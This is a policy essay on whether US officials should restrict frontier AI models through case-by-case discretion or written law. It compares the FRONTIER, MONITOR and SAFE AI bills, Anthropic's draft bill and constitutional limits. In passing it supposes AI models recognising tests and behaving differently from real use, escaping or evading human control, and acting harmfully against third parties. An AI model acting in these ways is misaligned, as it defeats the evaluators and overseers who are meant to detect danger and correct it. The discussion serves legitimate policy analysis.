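Officials can use their discretion to act within hours, as they did against Fable 5. A written law can work just as quickly once it exists, because Congress can let officials issue emergency orders that take effect as soon as the company receives them. But passing a law is slow, and officials deciding how to respond to Claude Mythos Preview in April could not have waited for Congress, which had still not passed a frontier AI law by December.

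Officials may also know things they can't publish. Senator Mark Warner's account of the Mythos test on classified systems, if accurate, is an example. Publishing how a model broke in would help the next attacker. The law already has ways to handle this. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court considered a presidential order that forced a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects near a US Navy site. It held that the company was entitled to see and respond to the unclassified evidence, but that the government could withhold the classified evidence. This remedy is imperfect if all the important evidence is classified, but the company at least learns what it is accused of.

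Another argument is that a list of dangers will always leave some out. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, made this argument in a statement carried by Capitol Releases: "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." For example, the July text of the FRONTIER Act, one of the three federal bills, counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause more than $1 billion of property damage, but excludes falls in the value of shares. A model that set off a stock market crash might fall outside that definition. A law can include a catch-all clause, as the EU did when it let the Commission designate models below its computing threshold, but a broader clause gives officials more discretion. Freedman wants competing private verifiers to keep the tests current, and doesn't want officials to decide each case.

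The best-known precedent for the argument that companies will game written rules is Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to recognise the standard laboratory test and cut their emissions while it ran. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. An AI model can learn to tell tests from real use even if nobody intends it to. But a government can publish what a model must not be able to do and still keep the test questions secret, as examiners do with school exams. The need to protect the questions is a poor reason to hide who makes the decision or how a company can object to it.

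There is even some evidence that broad standards produce more consistent decisions than detailed rules. John and Valerie Braithwaite (1995) compared nursing home inspections in the United States, where inspectors applied hundreds of specific rules, with those in Australia, where they applied 31 broad standards. The Australian inspectors agreed with one another more, because each American inspector, faced with hundreds of rules, chose which ones to check. But the Australian inspectors worked from a published list and discussed their findings with staff and residents. The result therefore supports broad standards much more than it supports letting an official decide alone using unpublished criteria.

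### The case against it

The most obvious complaint about case-by-case discretion is unequal treatment. Officials gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request. Timing explains much of that difference, but without a written test, neither Anthropic nor the officials can show whether the treatment was fair. A published standard would protect both companies and honest officials.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress fears that officials will use their discretion as leverage over companies. A licensing law would also give them leverage, since a regulator can always find fault with an application. But a company refused a licence under a statute can usually check the refusal against the statute's test and challenge it in court. Even if officials never use their leverage, a company that fears a shutdown may keep quiet about policies it would otherwise criticise, and this would leave no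 record.

Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute both worry about arbitrary power. Such power hurts small developers most, because a start-up planning a model for next year and its investors have to guess what officials will want. Officials could reply that an informal conversation gives a company faster and more specific answers than a regulation would, which is true for the few companies that can get one.

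Users and foreign governments are worse off because nobody consults them. Britain lost Fable 5, and an ally that can't predict when it will lose another model has a reason to choose a slightly weaker open-weight model, even a Chinese one, that nobody can switch off. A written rule could still cut off foreign users, but a hospital abroad could read it before choosing a supplier.

Companies have less protection in court against export-control decisions than against the decisions of most federal agencies. Normally a company can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions, and ask a judge to overturn a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Lutnick cited in June, exempts decisions made under it from that kind of review. A company can still argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers or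 violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win than a claim that the decision was arbitrary. Members of Congress from both parties questioned Lutnick about the order in a letter, which defenders of discretion can cite as a substitute for court review, but the letter did not lift the order.

I think the case against discretion is stronger wherever officials have time to write rules down. Most arguments for discretion support letting officials act fast in an emergency, keep some evidence secret and update the test they apply. None of them is a reason to hide the procedure from companies or allies.

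### Three bills in Congress

Representative Lori Trahan's office summarised a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model.

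| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | One Democrat; a Republican co-led the July version | One Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| Who tests models | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Normal position before release | The developer may release unless the government steps in | The developer needs approval | The model must meet government safety standards |
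| Binding federal safety standards | None | Set through the approval process | Yes |

MONITOR is a true licensing system. Hashim and colleagues describe it as formalising what the Trump administration already does. They are right about the outcome, since OpenAI in effect waited for permission to launch GPT-5.6. MONITOR would still be a large change for developers, because the law would require them to get permission and the government could no longer describe the process as voluntary.

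FRONTIER relies on private verifiers to judge whether a developer's safety measures are good enough. Under the July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), the verifiers decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is what Kaplow calls a standard, and it is loose enough that two verifiers could agree on every test result but reach opposite conclusions because one expects AI to bring greater benefits in medicine.

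Supporters say competition will keep the verifiers good. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that no developer wants to hire a verifier known to be slow or incompetent, and that Commerce can take away the licence of one that does biased work. The threat of losing a licence is reassuring, but competition is less so, because a developer might also prefer a verifier known to be lenient. Freedman wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", but the July text protects them from nearly all lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct, and the main penalty would be losing the licence after the catastrophe.

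The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece about an earlier draft of the bill, argues that private firms should compete to invent the tests, rather than leaving testing to the government, because "the tests don't exist yet". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which criticises a similar proposal, notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry. It also warns that CAISI's capacity limits how good any pre-release test can be. This limit matters most for the SAFE AI Act, which would require far more of the government's testers, and as of November CAISI had no permanent leader.

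#### Use inside the company

SAFE most directly addresses the gap that the July break-ins exposed, since a review before release does little about a company's internal tests. Under SAFE, government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, a description that closely fits the attack on Hugging Face. The July FRONTIER text also let the Commerce Secretary halt development or internal use, but only in an emergency. MONITOR's approval requirement applies to release.

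SAFE would go further still by letting CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues write that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. This would give CAISI a great deal of discretion, although supporters present the bill as an alternative to improvised decisions. Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, praised the "clear rules" it would give companies, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The rules would make clear who decides and which duties apply, but CAISI would set the limit on growth.

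#### Appeals and starting dates

The July FRONTIER text gives a developer a hearing and then a court case, on a fixed timetable. SAFE's sponsors promise "due process". If Congress created a licence under MONITOR and did not exempt it from the Administrative Procedure Act, a developer could challenge a refusal under that Act, which Anthropic could not do in June.

SAFE's biggest weakness is its delay. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. At UK AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about fourteenfold before the standards took effect. The July FRONTIER text set shorter deadlines of 180 days for the main regulations and a year for large developers to publish safety frameworks. Regulators need time to hire people and consult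 the public, but during those 18 months the government would have an emergency power and few rules to guide its use, much like the situation the bill is meant to end.

Kaplow's reasoning also exposes a flaw in the July FRONTIER text, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and lets the regulator raise that threshold but never lower it. As training gets more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. Only Congress could then lower it to cover the model, which would be much harder than a change by the regulator.

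#### State laws

The three bills would not override stronger state laws, unlike most earlier federal proposals. The July version of FRONTIER would have blocked new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. A Senate draft in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would also have overridden state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI judged another proposal, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet but harmful overall because it would override state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock wanted Congress to fix that part and pass the rest.

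Without the override, developers would have to follow a federal law in addition to the state rules. The override was also what industry most wanted from a federal law, so dropping it may have lost the bills supporters they will need. None had passed by early December, and any of them would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### What Anthropic has asked for

In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*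 (2026). Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, and the laboratories could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

Anthropic confirmed the draft. Its spokesperson said the draft would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish their findings and accept independent evaluation, according to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

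Hashim is right that the draft's test would make it harder to restrict a model, at least if it replaced the government's other powers. On the public evidence, Amazon's finding about Fable 5 would have fallen far short of the $1 billion threshold, so the draft would have protected Anthropic from the June order. But the July FRONTIER text used the same two numbers, and it also made its emergency procedure the only way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophe. Any meaningful written test will stop officials from doing some things they can do today. The disagreement is about how high to set the threshold, and $1 billion or 50 people is high for a danger that officials have to prove before it happens.

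Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for much more in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Amodei would also have developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported his September call for a slowdown.

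The waiting period is the most rule-like part of the plan. It requires proof only that a model is much stronger than the last one, not that it is dangerous. Regulators would still have to define "much stronger", and developers would have a reason to release several modest improvements instead of one large one. Compliance would also be hard to check, because a company can use a model internally without telling anyone. This may be one reason the plan includes evaluators inside the laboratories. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had already called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions.

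#### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes a regulator that serves the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. A rule that costs every developer $50 million a year would barely affect Anthropic but could put a small rival out of business.

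Whether rules on frontier AI favor the companies that ask for them depends on the details. The July FRONTIER text limited its heaviest duties to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so a start-up would have been exempt. A law like that burdens the companies asking for it more than their smaller competitors. A waiting period would also hurt the developer with the strongest model most, because rivals could use the time to catch up. But if every frontier developer has to wait, the leaders spend less on competing with each other and customers wait longer for better products. That alone is reason for some suspicion when four competitors agree that they should all slow down, even if their fears are genuine.

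The charge seems more convincing as an objection to the October draft than as an argument for keeping things as they are. The draft would have limited the government's power over Anthropic and let laboratories pay their own evaluators. But a company has to influence a written rule in public, against opponents who can read the draft, whereas it can influence a discretionary decision with one phone call to the right person. Sacks himself made such a call in May, before Trump postponed the executive order.

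### A power with conditions attached

Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, argued in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) that governments can't do without discretion but usually have more than they need. He recommended limiting its scope, making officials explain how they use it, and having someone else check the result. Section 8 of the July FRONTIER text sets out all three measures in unusual detail.

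It lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definition uses the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon in a way that public sources could not, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. Much as in California's SB 1047, information does not count if people could also get it from a source other than an AI model.

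The Secretary can start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary judgement. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary must explain the urgency in writing. The order must state its basis, what would end it and the fix, if there is one.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Order takes effect | On delivery to the company |
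| Congress receives a copy | 3 days after the order |
| Company asks for a hearing | 10 days after delivery |
| Secretary decides after the hearing | 30 days after the request |
| Provisional order ends | 45 days after delivery, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that is sooner |
| Final order ends unless the Secretary renews it | 90 days |
| Secretary answers a request to lift an order | 14 days |

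At the hearing, the Secretary has to justify the order. A final order requires a full written finding, and each renewal requires a new one based on the facts at the time. The company can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must treat the case as urgent but can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could lead to up to ten years in prison.

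The Secretary need not shut a model down. An order can cover certain users, purposes or ways of reaching the model, and can apply only while a particular safeguard is missing. In June, such an order might have required Anthropic to block one kind of request about software flaws until it had a better classifier. The rest of Fable 5 could have stayed online, in Britain as well as in America. A narrow order depends on the company being able to separate the restricted uses or users from the rest. Anthropic could identify types of request with a classifier, but it could not sort its users by nationality.

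The bill's time limits would have changed little in June, because Commerce lifted its controls after 18 days, well before a provisional order would have expired. Under the bill, a court could have reviewed the order in that time only if Anthropic had raised a constitutional claim. Anthropic would have gained written reasons, a description of the fix and, if it had asked, a hearing. These would have been useful, since the two sides spent much of June arguing over what the government wanted.

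Under an earlier draft, according to the Washington Examiner, a state or federal attorney general would have had to ask a court to block a model after a verifier found it too dangerous. Going to court first gives a company more protection, but it could take days or weeks, and a government that believes an attack is under way won't want to wait. A compromise would let the Secretary act at once and require the government to go to court within a few days to keep the order in force.

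#### The gaps

Section 8 requires the Secretary to apply published testing methods when making a final decision, but only if Commerce has published any. A Secretary who publishes nothing has less to prove, so the bill encourages the secrecy it is supposed to reduce. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline for publishing the methods. The Secretary also has to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so a model could be offline for 45 days while only the company and a few congressional committees knew the official reasons.

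At a hearing, the company is entitled to all the information the Secretary relied on, with no exception for classified evidence. An official with a classified report would have to show it to the company, leave it out and risk losing, or argue that another law overrides this requirement. The rule in the wind farm case, under which the company sees only the unclassified evidence, would work better.

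The most important gap is in the clause meant to stop officials from bypassing the procedure. It makes section 8 the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause doesn't cover orders that give another reason. Lutnick's June letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the technology, and a later Secretary could write the same letter. Officials could also call a danger serious but not imminent. A court might recognize the pretext if the real reason was obvious, but it would be safer for Congress to limit the export power as well.

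Other members of Congress have proposed simpler powers. After the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The bill would also authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). A working off-switch is useful under any of these laws, because a company without one could be unable to obey a shutdown order.

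### Restraint before publication

The Constitution may limit all of these designs. American courts are more hostile to stopping speech in advance, which they call prior restraint, than to punishing it afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges close newspapers, though it accepted that the government might stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a restraint.

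The closest parallel to restricting a dangerous model may be a 1979 case in which a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had pieced the explanation together largely from public sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right. The case gives some support to restraining information that could cause mass death. It also shows that a restraint becomes pointless once copies are public, a problem officials also face with open-weight models.

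This matters only if restricting a model restricts speech. The encryption cases help developers who publish their models' weights more than those who keep them private, although few people read weights for the ideas in them. The developer of a closed model has to argue that the model's answers are speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death declined to hold, at that stage of the case, that a chatbot's output was speech. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

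If courts treat it as speech, the choice between rules and discretion becomes a constitutional one. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a mayor decide, with no real criteria, who could put newspaper racks on the pavement. The publisher did not have to show that the mayor had been unfair, because the lack of criteria made unfairness too hard to detect. Conner has the same worry about AI restrictions. In 1999 a federal appeals panel similarly found the licensing of encryption exports unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion and courts could not review their decisions promptly. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the export rules before the court could decide.

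*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, set three conditions for licensing speech. The censor must go to court quickly or let the film be shown, must carry the burden of proof, and can hold the film back only briefly before a judge decides. Section 8 meets the second condition but probably not the others, since the company has to ask for the hearing and could wait 45 days without reaching a judge. MONITOR's approval requirement would face the same test. A court could avoid applying the test by treating the bills as product safety rules, like a law on aircraft software, rather than as laws on speech. That argument is stronger the more the bills' legal test focuses on what a model can do, such as completing a cyberattack, and weaker if officials start judging which opinions it expresses.

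The Constitution also limits informal requests. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books but sent distributors notices about titles it found objectionable, and police officers followed up. The Supreme Court rejected the claim that this was only advice. It confirmed in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may try to persuade a company but may not use threats to make it suppress speech. If model output counts as speech, OpenAI could have argued that the June request to limit GPT-5.6 was a threat. It complied instead, so no court has had to decide whether the request was constitutional.
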